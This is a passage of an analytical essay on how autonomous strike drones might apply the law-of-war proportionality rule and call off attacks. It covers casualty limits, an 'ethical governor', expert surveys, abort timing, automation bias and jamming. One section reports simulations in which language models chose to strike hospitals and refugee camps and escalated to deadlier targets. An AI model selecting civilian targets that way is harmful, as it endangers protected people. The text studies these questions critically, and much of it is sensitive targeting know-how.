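### Double effect and the duty to accept risk

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, is a moral background to the distinction between intended and incidental harm. It permits an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act is permissible in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. A strike on the radar that may kill somebody in the house can meet these conditions. Striking the house to frighten the village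 into expelling the radar crew would fail the third condition, even if it killed fewer people, because the deaths would be the means of frightening the village.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer found this requirement too lenient, because attackers could satisfy it just by not wanting civilians to die. He added that they must also try to reduce the harm and accept risk to themselves to do so. One of his examples was the Free French airmen who bombed targets in occupied France from low altitude, which made their bombing more accurate but put them in greater danger.

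In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued that a state owes more to its own soldiers than to enemy civilians who are not under its control. Walzer and Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care around enemy civilians as around their own. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, find that international law gives no clear answer, and that many states in recent wars have put their soldiers' safety ahead of avoiding civilian casualties.

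Meeting Walzer's demand can still put airmen at risk, even though an autonomous drone has no crew and is expendable. If the drone aborts, the radar survives, and the risk passes to the airmen who have to fly past it. In a comment printed with Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel's *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019), the Israeli law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer suggests expressing military advantage in lives saved wherever possible.

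Suppose the army plans 20 flights with two people on each, and the radar adds a 1% chance that each aircraft will be shot down, killing both. Destroying the radar then prevents 20 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.4 expected deaths among the airmen and causes 0.15 among civilians. If both kinds of death count equally, the strike looks justified. If the army should accept three deaths among its airmen to spare one civilian, the expected civilian deaths count as 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 and the strike looks wrong. These figures are invented, but any program that compares the two sides needs such a ratio, and neither the Protocol nor the philosophers provide one.

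Kremnitzer proposes another check, asking how many of one's own civilians the enemy could acceptably kill for a similar gain. A commander who asks this before launch may realize they have overestimated the radar's importance, but the question still doesn't produce a number that software could use.

### A ban on striking when the sensor detects anyone

Under the simplest rule, the drone aborts if it detects any person within a set distance of the target. The software doesn't have to estimate military advantage or compare it with the expected civilian harm, and people can test the rule by checking how often the software detects a person who is there.

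In the radar case, the drone would strike the apparently empty yard, ignoring the family indoors, but abort if it saw a child in the yard. It would also abort if it saw a soldier from the radar's crew, even though a soldier's presence gives the vehicle no legal protection. Working radars usually have crews, so the rule could prevent many lawful attacks, and an enemy who learned of it could post a guard outside. Letting the drone ignore soldiers would solve that problem, but it would then have to tell soldiers from farm workers in a few seconds.

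### A fixed casualty limit

A commander could instead store a maximum number of expected civilian deaths. The American casualty cut-off value is a precedent. According to Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), the reported value for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008 was 35.

Copying such a value into a drone would change how the value works, because a jammed drone can't refer the decision to a higher commander or have its own commander judge whether a strike below the limit is justified. The drone would abort above the limit and strike below it, so a number meant to trigger extra scrutiny would become permission to kill up to that many people.

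A single limit also does not account for what the strike would achieve. With a limit of one expected death, the drone would treat a radar guarding an enemy headquarters the same as one the enemy was about to scrap. Commanders can reduce this problem by setting a separate limit for each target and making it expire after a short time.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a more elaborate system in the late 2000s with US Army funding. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and works roughly as follows:

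1. The governor converts sensor readings and mission information into statements, such as "the object is a radar vehicle" or "the object is inside the permitted area".
2. It checks these statements against prohibitions taken from the law of war and the army's rules of engagement. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
3. It looks for a positive instruction to attack this kind of target. Without one, it also blocks the attack.
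4. It compares the available weapons and ways of using them, looking for an option that is likely to destroy the target with little civilian harm. The more militarily necessary the target, the more harm the governor tolerates.
5. If it finds an acceptable option, it permits the attack. Otherwise the weapon stays silent.

The default is therefore not to fire. Arkin's team demonstrated a prototype in computer simulations, one of which was based on a 2006 incident in which American forces had a drone picture of Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery but did not fire. The simulated drone also held its fire, because a stored rule protected the cemetery.

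In the radar case, the second and third steps are fairly simple if people have written good rules. The fourth step involves little comparison because the drone carries only one warhead, so the result depends on how much civilian harm the commander's rating of the radar allows. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and a leading critic of these weapons, distinguishes the easy proportionality problem of choosing the weapon and method that will do the least harm from the hard one of deciding whether the attack is worth the harm at all. The governor's search addresses the easy problem, but its answer to the hard one comes from the rating that a person entered beforehand.

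### Weighted scoring

Another method scores each consideration, weights the scores and adds them up. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to calculate the weights automatically. They mainly want to test military AI in simulations too numerous for people to judge one by one. They have a human design the scores beforehand and choose among the final options, but they add that an autonomous system could use the same method to decide whether to fire.

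In one example, an autonomous weapon protects a patrol from approaching armoured vehicles. A simulation compares two scenarios to find which is more suitable for using the weapon. It scores each on force protection, which stands for military advantage, and on proportionality, where a higher score means the weapon is more likely to be permitted to attack. The first scenario averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10.

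| How the method sets the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Total, scenario 1 | Total, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From how the variation in scores is spread across the scenarios | 54% | 46% | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| From how far that spread differs from an expert's prior figures | 7% | 93% | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| From how each attribute's spread compares with the other's | 50% | 50% | 9.5 | 9.0 |

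The first and third methods favour scenario 1, and the second strongly favours scenario 2. The ranking reverses when the weight on force protection falls below about 46%, which is only eight percentage points below the weight from the first method. The 93% is large because the expert's figures for proportionality differed more from the simulated ones than the figures for force protection did, so it does not show that the expert valued civilians highly.

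A more basic problem appears in an example from Akay and colleagues, who say casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario and hardly vary. This makes sense for choosing between options that would all kill about the same number of people, but not for deciding whether to attack. If every option would kill 50 civilians, those deaths would count for little. The paper also assumes that someone has already found acceptable ways to measure ethical harm, but much of the dispute over proportionality is about how to do that.

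### Where the methods give different answers

The table compares the methods in four versions of the radar case. As before, each visible civilian has a 60% chance of dying, and the house adds 0.10 expected deaths. The fixed limit is one expected death. The governor's rating allows two, because the commander considers the radar important.

In the weighted score, destroying the radar earns eight military points. Each option also starts with ten points for protecting civilians and loses five for each expected death. Aborting earns no military points but keeps all ten for protecting civilians. The two kinds of points have equal weight.

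| What the drone encounters | Expected civilian deaths | Ban on any detected person | Fixed limit | Ethical governor | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The yard looks empty | 0.15 | Strike | Strike | Strike | Strike |
| One civilian is visible | 0.70 | Abort | Strike | Strike | Strike |
| Three civilians are visible | 1.90 | Abort | Abort | Strike | Abort |
| The yard looks empty, but the radar has lost its military value since launch | 0.15 | Strike | Strike | Strike | Strike |

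With one civilian in view, three of the methods would have the drone attack, even though the attack would probably kill that person. The law does not automatically forbid this, but many officers would hesitate, and some would wait to see whether the person walked away. With three civilians in view, small changes in the settings determine whether the drone attacks. If the military points counted for 60% of the score instead of 50%, the weighted method would also have it attack.

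In the last row, all four methods give the same answer, which is probably wrong. If the radar no longer protects anything important, even a small risk to the family could be excessive. The drone attacks because its stored information is out of date, and a more sophisticated formula would not correct that.

### How much experts disagree about proportionality

A programmer might consult experts to find the right settings. *Unreliable protection* (2020), by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, reports an experiment on how much experts agree, and their 2019 Hebrew report gives detailed results. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 ordinary Americans.

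Each participant read about attacks on an enemy army's main headquarters and on a relatively small air base. The researchers told them that no less harmful way existed to achieve the same result. Participants who considered the target legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, permissible up to a number of civilian deaths they had to name, or permissible almost regardless of how many civilians it killed. They could also decline to answer.

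Most academics and officers avoided the two extreme answers, while ordinary Americans divided fairly evenly among the three. On average, the experts also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule implies. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier study of 331 legal experts' views on targeted killings, also found that the experts' judgements respond to relevant facts. Experts therefore seem to understand the principle, but the numbers they named for the headquarters and the air base varied enormously.

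| Group | Headquarters: median deaths allowed | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median deaths allowed | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| Ordinary Americans | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

At least a quarter of the academics who named a number would have forbidden an attack on the headquarters that killed 100 civilians, and at least a quarter would have allowed one that killed 400. The officers' median answer for the headquarters was 50, but a few very large answers raised their average to 11,448.

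Statman and colleagues considered a group reasonably consistent if the range of the middle half of its answers was no larger than the median. None of the four groups, American academics, other academics, American officers and Israeli officers, met this standard for either target. The non-American academics came closest, with a ratio of range to median of 1.15 for the headquarters. American officers were the least consistent, with a ratio of 5.43 for the same target. Combat experience made no substantial difference, but nationality did. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers.

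Irrelevant details also influenced some answers. The researchers first asked some participants about an attack that would kill 30 civilians. This number affected the later answers of academics and ordinary Americans, but the researchers found no such effect among officers.

The experiment probably overstates the disagreement among officers planning a real attack. The descriptions were short, so participants had to guess how much the headquarters mattered, and Kremnitzer thinks different guesses explain part of the variation. Officers in the same army would share intelligence and orders. The radar case also involves far fewer deaths. Statman and colleagues note that people become less sensitive to differences as numbers grow, so experts might agree more closely about whether to risk one life than whether to risk 200.

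Still, the results are strong evidence that there is no correct exchange rate for programmers to look up. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient," Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute. An army that adopted the median officer's rate would have a consistent rule, but a large share of its own officers would reject it as too strict or too permissive.

Amichai Cohen, an Israeli legal scholar who commented on the 2019 report, believes the principle protects civilians mainly through the process it requires: gathering information, planning to reduce harm, giving warnings where possible, leaving the decision to whoever knows most about its effects, and investigating afterwards. He therefore thinks the search for a number is misguided. *In Bello Proportionality*, a 2022 article on the experiment's philosophical implications, suggests viewing the rule through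 virtue ethics, which judges people by the character their conduct expresses. Either approach makes the rule harder to program, because compliance then depends on how conscientiously people reached the decision.

### Language models given strike decisions

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can discuss military advantage and law in ordinary language, so they might seem better suited to this problem. Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested three of them in simulated wars: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

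Each simulation had six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model. In each of 14 turns, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the possible targets were plainly civilian, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Five others were dual-use (serving both civilian and military purposes), such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall assigned each of the ten targets a civilian death toll, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, by averaging three historical cases. He ran 30 simulations per model, divided equally between conflicts in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea.

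| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | About two thirds | About one third | About one sixth |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Strikes on civilian targets were rare even for LLaMA, at about 1.4% of the maximum of 252 actions that the six countries could take in a simulation. But choosing a hospital or a refugee camp as a target violates the principle of distinction, so it is not a borderline judgement about proportionality. A planning tool that proposed such targets even occasionally would need close supervision.

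The models also chose deadlier targets as the wars continued. The average number of assumed deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The region made little difference to how often the models attacked civilian targets.

Drinkall acknowledges that the design may have encouraged violence, because half of the available actions were strikes. No human players faced the same choices, so the results cannot show whether officers would have done better. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one might behave very differently. The study is useful mainly as evidence that the choice of model can change how many civilians a plan endangers. It has little bearing on the drone over the yard, which has to judge one strike in seconds, and more on software that might suggest targets to the commander beforehand.

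### Whether the judgement has to be human

Others share the ICRC's view that people should make this judgement. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, argued in 2012 that killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the particular case, much as a trial would be if a machine replaced the judge. Sharkey objects on more practical grounds, saying he knows of no sensor or objective measure that would let a machine determine whether suffering is disproportionate. Some of the defence industry also supports human control, at least for software that advises people. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German arms manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, concludes that a human should be the "final and sole decision-maker".

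By contrast, Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law prescribes an analysis, whether a person or a machine performs it. He also notes that states have not agreed that the law requires a human to select and engage targets.

The experiment by Statman and colleagues weakens any claim that human judgement is reliably correct. It weakens Asaro's argument much less, since that argument concerns whether somebody has taken the decision seriously and would apply even if people often decided badly. But the ICRC's solution of judging everything at activation may not meet Asaro's standard, because a commander who approves every possible strike across a search area has not considered the particular person who later walks into the yard. The case of the radar that has lost its value supports Sharkey more directly. A well-informed officer would probably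 notice the change, and none of the four programmed methods would.

In 2013, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, an American military lawyer, doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage on their own. But they thought people could set a cautious limit on civilian harm for each type of target in advance and adjust it as the battle changed. On this view, a human still judges how much harm is acceptable, and the drone only checks whether a strike would stay within the limit.

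This argument is persuasive for the 200 m circle. The commander knows which radar is in the yard and why it matters that afternoon, so a limit chosen for that strike could still be sensible 28 minutes later. The argument is much less persuasive for a search of 900 km², where the military advantage and the danger to civilians would vary from one radar to the next. It also depends on adjusting the values, which is impossible once the link is lost. A jammed drone therefore needs values that expire quickly and an order to abort when they do.

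The advantage of setting values in advance, rather than relying on an officer's instinct, is that lawyers and senior commanders can question a written limit before anyone dies. The experiment suggests that they would disagree about the limit, but an army could settle that disagreement openly, whereas two officers relying on instinct might never discover that they were applying different rules.

### Whether machines without fear would spare more civilians

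Arkin believes that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot first at an unclear movement, while a robot can hold fire until it has better information, even if it is destroyed as a result. It also would not act out of revenge for friends who were killed. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

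These figures are good evidence that troops under pressure often fail to follow the law. Statman and colleagues also expect soldiers to use force more freely when they feel threatened, although their experiment did not test this. Arkin's argument is strongest for a robot that would replace a soldier at a checkpoint or in a house search.

The argument that autonomous weapons would show more restraint because they feel no fear is weaker for strike drones, because a remote pilot is already far from danger. The crew in the Kabul strike were trying to protect people at the airport but did not fear for their own lives, and they still mistook an aid worker for a bomber. A lack of fear does not guarantee restraint in software either. The language models in Drinkall's simulations had no lives to protect, yet they selected deadlier targets as the wars went on.

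Arkin is right that an army can accept the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a soldier, so it can have a drone abort in doubtful cases where it might not ask a soldier to wait. Whether civilians benefit depends on the army's orders, because it could also use drones to attack radars in villages where it would never have risked sending a crew.

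## Calling off an attack already under way

An army willing to lose a drone can order it to abort in doubtful cases, but the order protects civilians only if the drone or a supervisor detects the danger in time. In the radar case, a child may walk into the yard after the drone has begun its dive. The law requires attackers to stop an attack that has become unlawful, but their ability to do so depends on the few seconds of flight remaining and on the radio link. Stopping is also dangerous because the drone still carries a live warhead.

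### What the duty requires and whom it binds

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as hospitals do, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A child in the yard doesn't automatically trigger this duty. In the earlier example, one visible civilian raised the expected deaths from 0.15 to 0.70, and somebody has to judge whether that is excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying the radar. A rule that makes the drone abort for anyone it detects is therefore stricter than the law. Attackers may also suspend an attack instead of cancelling it, so a drone with enough fuel could turn away, wait for the child to leave and come back.

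The preceding part of Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the duty to cancel does not specify who must act. The ICRC applies the rules on precautions to people who carry out attacks as well, which would include a supervisor watching the drone's video. The drone itself has no legal duties, but an officer at headquarters who learns of a ceasefire and a supervisor who sees the child could both have to stop the strike.

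The word "apparent" causes more difficulty, because nothing can become apparent to people who receive no information from the drone. On a narrow reading, the duty would never arise for a jammed drone, and an army could avoid it by building drones that report nothing. The ICRC's reading prevents this by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack, and to keep gathering information during the attack where feasible. In consultations described in UNIDIR's *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025), states and experts similarly suggested that armies continuously review the target's status and value, the surroundings, and whether jamming or a faulty sensor has affected the weapon.

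### Whether a drone that nobody can recall breaks the rule

States disagree about whether a person must be able to stop the weapon. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2023), several states infer from the duty to cancel an attack that people must be involved in real time when the weapon applies force. On that reading, launching a drone that nobody can recall breaks the rule, however carefully the commander set its limits. Germany argues instead that precautions do not necessarily require human intervention if users have enough assurance that the weapon will act predictably and lawfully, and that a weapon may deactivate itself. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the Geneva talks, the United States has denied that any treaty or customary rule requires human control.

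The ICRC takes a position between these two. It says that instructions given before launch are not enough, because the duty to cancel continues after launch. Nor does a self-deactivation feature fulfil that duty by itself, in its view. It wants weapons that let the user monitor the situation and intervene in time. But it also says that weapons without this ability must be able to destroy or neutralise themselves, so it evidently does not consider all such weapons unlawful.

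The way armies treat older weapons supports the more permissive reading. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and the standard Storm Shadow missile cannot receive new orders after launch, but armies do not treat either as unlawful for that reason. SIPRI cites the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol in support of the stricter reading. The commentary notes that attackers with long-range weapons may have no direct view of the target and says that "even greater caution is required", which sounds more like a demand for care before launch than a ban.

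A shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a drone may circle for half an hour as people come and go below. The most persuasive view is that an army may launch a drone it cannot recall only if no feasible alternative would be safer for civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher argue similarly in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would probably cause less civilian harm, is as likely to succeed and poses no significant risk to its operator. Heavy jamming may rule out that alternative. It is a weaker excuse for building a drone without an antenna, as the builders of the Zaporizhzhia drones reportedly did, because nobody can then recall the drone even when the link would have worked.

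### How much time there is to turn away

The drone in the radar case can recognise a person from 200 m and flies at 30 m/s, so it would hit the vehicle 6.7 seconds later. Much of that time is useless for an abort, because the drone cannot turn on the spot. If it can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², the radius of its tightest turn is

R = v² ÷ a = 30² ÷ 10 = 90 m.

Suppose the drone must stay at least d = 60 m from the vehicle, in case the warhead explodes during the turn. If it starts turning at a distance x, the centre of its turning circle is 90 m to one side, and √(x² + R²) from the vehicle. The drone's closest approach to the vehicle is this distance minus the radius. Setting the closest approach to 60 m gives

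x = √((R + d)² − R²) = √(150² − 90²) = 120 m.

The drone must therefore start turning 120 m from the vehicle. If it recognises a person at 200 m, it flies another 80 m before reaching that point, which takes 2.7 seconds. After that, it can still turn, but not by enough to keep the full distance.

The operator of a real loitering munition, the small American Switchblade 300, can cancel a dive until about four seconds before impact. The drone in the example would also take four seconds to cover the last 120 m. The exact match is a coincidence, since the Switchblade is lighter and dives faster, but it suggests the calculation is realistic.

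| Speed | Distance at which the drone recognises a person | Distance at which it must start turning | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 200 m | 92 m | 5.4 s |
| 30 m/s | 200 m | 120 m | 2.7 s |
| 45 m/s | 200 m | 167 m | 0.7 s |
| 30 m/s | 300 m | 120 m | 6.0 s |

A faster drone needs a wider turn and reaches the last point where it can turn away sooner, so a 50% increase in speed cuts the time left to call off the attack by almost three quarters. Flying more slowly would help civilians but give soldiers on the ground longer to shoot the drone down. A better camera gives more time without slowing the drone, but only if the person is in the open. If a shed hides a child until the drone is 130 m away, only a third of a second remains to call off the attack.

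A delayed radio link reduces the time further. If the picture and the abort command each take half a second to arrive, the supervisor has 1.7 seconds to notice the child, understand the danger and press the button. If each takes a second, which is plausible over a satellite link, 0.7 seconds remain. Drivers surprised by an obstacle typically need about a second and a half to start braking, and the obstacle is usually much easier to see than a child who is eight pixels tall. The supervisor might just manage to abort in time with the shorter delay, but almost certainly not with the longer one.

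An earlier warning would help much more than faster reactions. If a second drone over the village shows children entering the yard when the strike drone is 1 km away, the supervisor has 29 seconds, minus the delay, to abort. Supervision is therefore most useful before the final approach, when people can also act on news that no camera would show, such as a ceasefire.

### A supervisor, an abort rule or both

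Most loitering munitions appear to rely on a person to call off an attack. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, examined 24 types and found that manufacturers or other sources described most as having an "abort" or "wave-off" function. An operator can use it if, for example, a civilian enters the area. The operator of an Israeli Harop can abort and then attack again with the same drone. The Taiwanese Chien Hsiang, like the Harpy, aborts automatically if the radar signal it is following disappears.

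This is better evidence of what manufacturers offer than of what happens in combat. Bode and Watts relied on public sources, many of them marketing material, and could not verify how armies use the weapons. By 2013, American troops in Afghanistan had reportedly used the function to call off more than a dozen Switchblade attacks to avoid civilian casualties. That shows the function can save lives, but not how often operators noticed a civilian too late.

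Invented figures make the alternatives easier to compare. Suppose that when a civilian is near the target, the drone's software recognises the person in time in 80% of attacks, and a supervisor with a good link does so in 60%. Suppose also that they miss people independently and that either can abort.

| Arrangement | Chance of an abort with a good link | Chance of an abort when the link is jammed | Main weakness |
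|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor who can intervene | 60% | 0% | Needs a fast link and constant attention |
| An abort rule on board | 80% | 80% | Reacts only to dangers that the developers anticipated |
| Both | 92% | 80% | Two sources of false alarms |

If the software and a supervisor can each abort the attack, it goes ahead only when both miss the civilian. This would happen in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of these attacks if their misses were independent. The real improvement would probably be smaller because both rely on the same camera, which can't show a person under a roof.

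The advantage also depends on whose decision is final. An army troubled by false alarms might let the supervisor overrule the software's aborts. If the supervisor wrongly dismisses one real warning in five, the chance of an abort with a good link falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 76%, compared with 80% for the software alone. It is therefore safer, in the last seconds, if either of them can stop the attack and an abort can't be reversed. A supervisor who thinks the software was wrong can send the drone round again after a proper look.

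### How far supervisors trust the machine

The software's presence alone could lower a supervisor's 60% success rate through automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Bode and Watts warn that operators of loitering munitions may trust a system's output uncritically under the stress of combat, and laboratory experiments support their concern.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

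The first result is more worrying for a drone with an onboard abort rule. The supervisor is there to catch the people the software misses, but the software gives no warning in those cases. If a supervisor who relies on the software notices only a quarter of these people, the combined chance of an abort falls from 92% to 85%.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by the psychologist Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments in which volunteers controlled a simulated armed drone. The volunteers saw a rapid series of pictures marked as friend or enemy, then had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their identification in more than half of the cases in one experiment and about two thirds in the other. Their first answers were right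 about 70% of the time, but their final answers only about half the time.

These volunteers were not trained operators, and they had to rely on memory, which makes advice more tempting. A supervisor has a live picture. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn suggest that knowing more about AI may help. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course might therefore do more harm than good.

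Professionals also make this kind of mistake. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, more than 20 times as long as the supervisor in the radar case would have. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a British parliamentary inquiry, Watts writes more generally that as air-defence operators changed from active controllers to passive supervisors, they sometimes lost track of the situation and of how the system selected its targets.

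Giving each supervisor more drones would make this worse. Bode and Watts report that the Polish manufacturer WB Group says one person can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once in a coordinated attack. A supervisor who checked ten video feeds in turn, for two seconds each, would see each feed only once every 20 seconds and would usually miss a period of 2.7 seconds. They could still call off the whole attack after a message from headquarters, but could hardly protect a child in the yard at one of the ten targets.

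### When the link is lost

Armies must decide before launch what the drone will do if it loses contact with its supervisor. The military case for continuing the attack is strong. Enemies are likely to jam most heavily around the things they most want to protect. If losing the link always ended the attack, they could protect a radar just by putting a jammer beside it. The army would then lose the main advantage of autonomy, and the radar could keep helping to shoot down its aircraft.

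The humanitarian case for stopping is that jamming has cut the drone off from its supervisor, the only person who could recognise a danger that its developers never thought of. The jamming may also disrupt satellite navigation, so the drone's estimate of its own position may be less reliable. And the commander may have approved the attack only because somebody would be watching, so the risk may no longer be acceptable.

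It also matters how recently a person last checked the scene. Suppose the supervisor sees that nobody is outside, and the link fails ten seconds before impact. A child who ran out of the house at 3 m/s would need 13 seconds to cover the 40 m to the vehicle, so the child is unlikely to reach it before impact but could still be close enough for the explosion to injure them. If the link fails five minutes before impact, what the supervisor last saw is a poor guide to who will be in the yard.

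The best rule is for the commander to ask before launch whether the attack would be lawful without a supervisor. If it would, the drone may continue after losing the link, within its original limits and with its own abort rule still active. If the approval depended on a supervisor, the drone should stop the attack unless the supervisor last checked the target only a few seconds earlier. Participants in the UNIDIR consultations wanted planners to gather information about the risk of jamming, and a commander who expects jamming cannot reasonably count on a supervisor still being connected at the end of the attack.

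The original 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive contained a narrower rule, which required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. This would stop a lock-on drone from switching its target from a tank to a tractor, but it would not make the drone turn away if a child were standing beside the tank.

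### The dangers of aborting

Aborting an attack moves the danger to another place. A drone that turns away 120 m from the vehicle is low, close to houses and still armed. It may have little battery left, and it has far fewer places to go than a drone that finds the yard empty and can fly to a field chosen beforehand. Planners can reduce this risk by choosing an approach that puts the escape route over open ground.

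In March 2022, during the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, a Soviet-made Tu-141 drone flew across Romania and Hungary and crashed beside a student residence in Zagreb, Croatia. Croatian investigators found that it had carried a bomb. The crash damaged about 40 parked cars but injured nobody. Although this was not a planned abort, it shows how far from its target an armed drone can come down when nobody controls where its flight ends.

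Making the warhead safe before a crash prevents an immediate explosion but leaves explosives on the ground, where a farmer or a child may find them. The treaty on cluster munitions addresses this danger. According to the ICRC, it exempts a weapon that scatters small explosive submunitions only if, among other conditions, each submunition has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and a way to deactivate itself. A drone with only one of these safeguards would become a hazard if it failed.

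The drone could also explode in the air, which Switchblade operators can order. In the radar case, this would extend the time to decide from 2.7 seconds to 4.7, because the drone would not need room to turn and could explode anywhere more than 60 m from the yard. But the fragments could hit people along the approach, and the drone's camera may not have covered that area. An explosion in the air is a reasonable last resort over a field but not over the village street.

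If the attack is called off, the target may also go on to kill people. In the earlier example, the surviving radar would cause 0.4 expected deaths among airmen. The risk can be much more immediate. Three days before the mistaken Kabul strike of August 2021, a suicide bomber at the airport killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans. The drone crew had good reason to fear letting a real bomber go, and this fear probably made it harder for them to consider that they were following an aid worker.

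Calling off the attack still looks better if the drone has correctly detected a civilian in the yard. The strike would cause an expected 0.70 civilian deaths, compared with 0.4 among the airmen if the radar survives, plus whatever risk the abort itself creates. The army may also be able to destroy the radar later or send its aircraft by another route. If the yard is empty, striking looks better because it would cause only 0.15 expected deaths. How readily the drone should abort therefore depends on how often its detections are wrong.

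### How sure the drone must be that it sees a civilian

The software might be unable to determine whether a shape is a person, or whether a person is a civilian. The law is clearer on the second question. Article 50(1) of the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, so the drone should not need proof of civilian status before it aborts. Visible clues can also be misleading. Participants in the UNIDIR consultations pointed out that herders in some regions carry weapons to protect their livestock, so software that treated anyone with a rifle as a soldier would endanger them.

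For the first doubt, a commander could compare the expected harm of striking with that of aborting. If p is the probability that the shape is a civilian, and a civilian in the yard has a 60% chance of dying in the strike, striking adds 0.6p expected deaths. Suppose aborting adds only 0.06, because the army can probably destroy the radar later. The drone should then abort if 0.6p is greater than 0.06, which means p is above 10%. If an aircraft has to pass the radar within minutes and aborting adds 0.3 expected deaths, the threshold rises to 50%.

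This calculation treats the deaths of airmen and civilians as equally bad, which is as disputable here as in the original decision to strike. It also makes the threshold depend on information the drone lacks, so a person has to set the threshold before launch. But it shows that waiting to abort until the software reports 90% confidence would make sense only if aborting led to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 expected deaths, nine times as many as when the army can probably destroy the radar later.

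Suspending the attack usually gives up less than cancelling it, so it should require even less certainty. At a radius of 90 m, the drone can fly a full circle in 19 seconds and look again. The ICRC's 1987 commentary supports this approach. According to SIPRI, it says commanders identifying a target must seek more information even if they have only slight doubt. But the radar crew may hear the drone while it circles and drive away or shoot at it.

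### False alarms and human shields

A lower threshold for aborting produces more false alarms. Suppose that civilians are near the target in ten of every 100 attacks, and that the software detects them in time in 95% of those attacks but wrongly reports civilians in 20% of the other 90. It would abort 9.5 attacks correctly and 18 unnecessarily, so about two thirds of its aborts would be mistakes. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 5% would cut the unnecessary aborts to 4.5, or about a third of all aborts.

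If commanders see drones abort because they mistook washing on a line for a person, they may raise the threshold too far or switch the rule off. An abort rule therefore has to be accurate enough for soldiers to tolerate it. The software could wait until it has detected a person continuously for one second before aborting, which would remove some brief errors. But that second would use more than a third of the 2.7 seconds available, so this works best for slow drones with good cameras.

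If the drone always aborts when it detects a person, an enemy could also protect a radar by keeping villagers beside it. Article 51(7) of the Protocol forbids using civilians as shields, and Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. But under Article 51(8), one side's violation does not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions, so villagers forced to stand beside the radar keep their protection.

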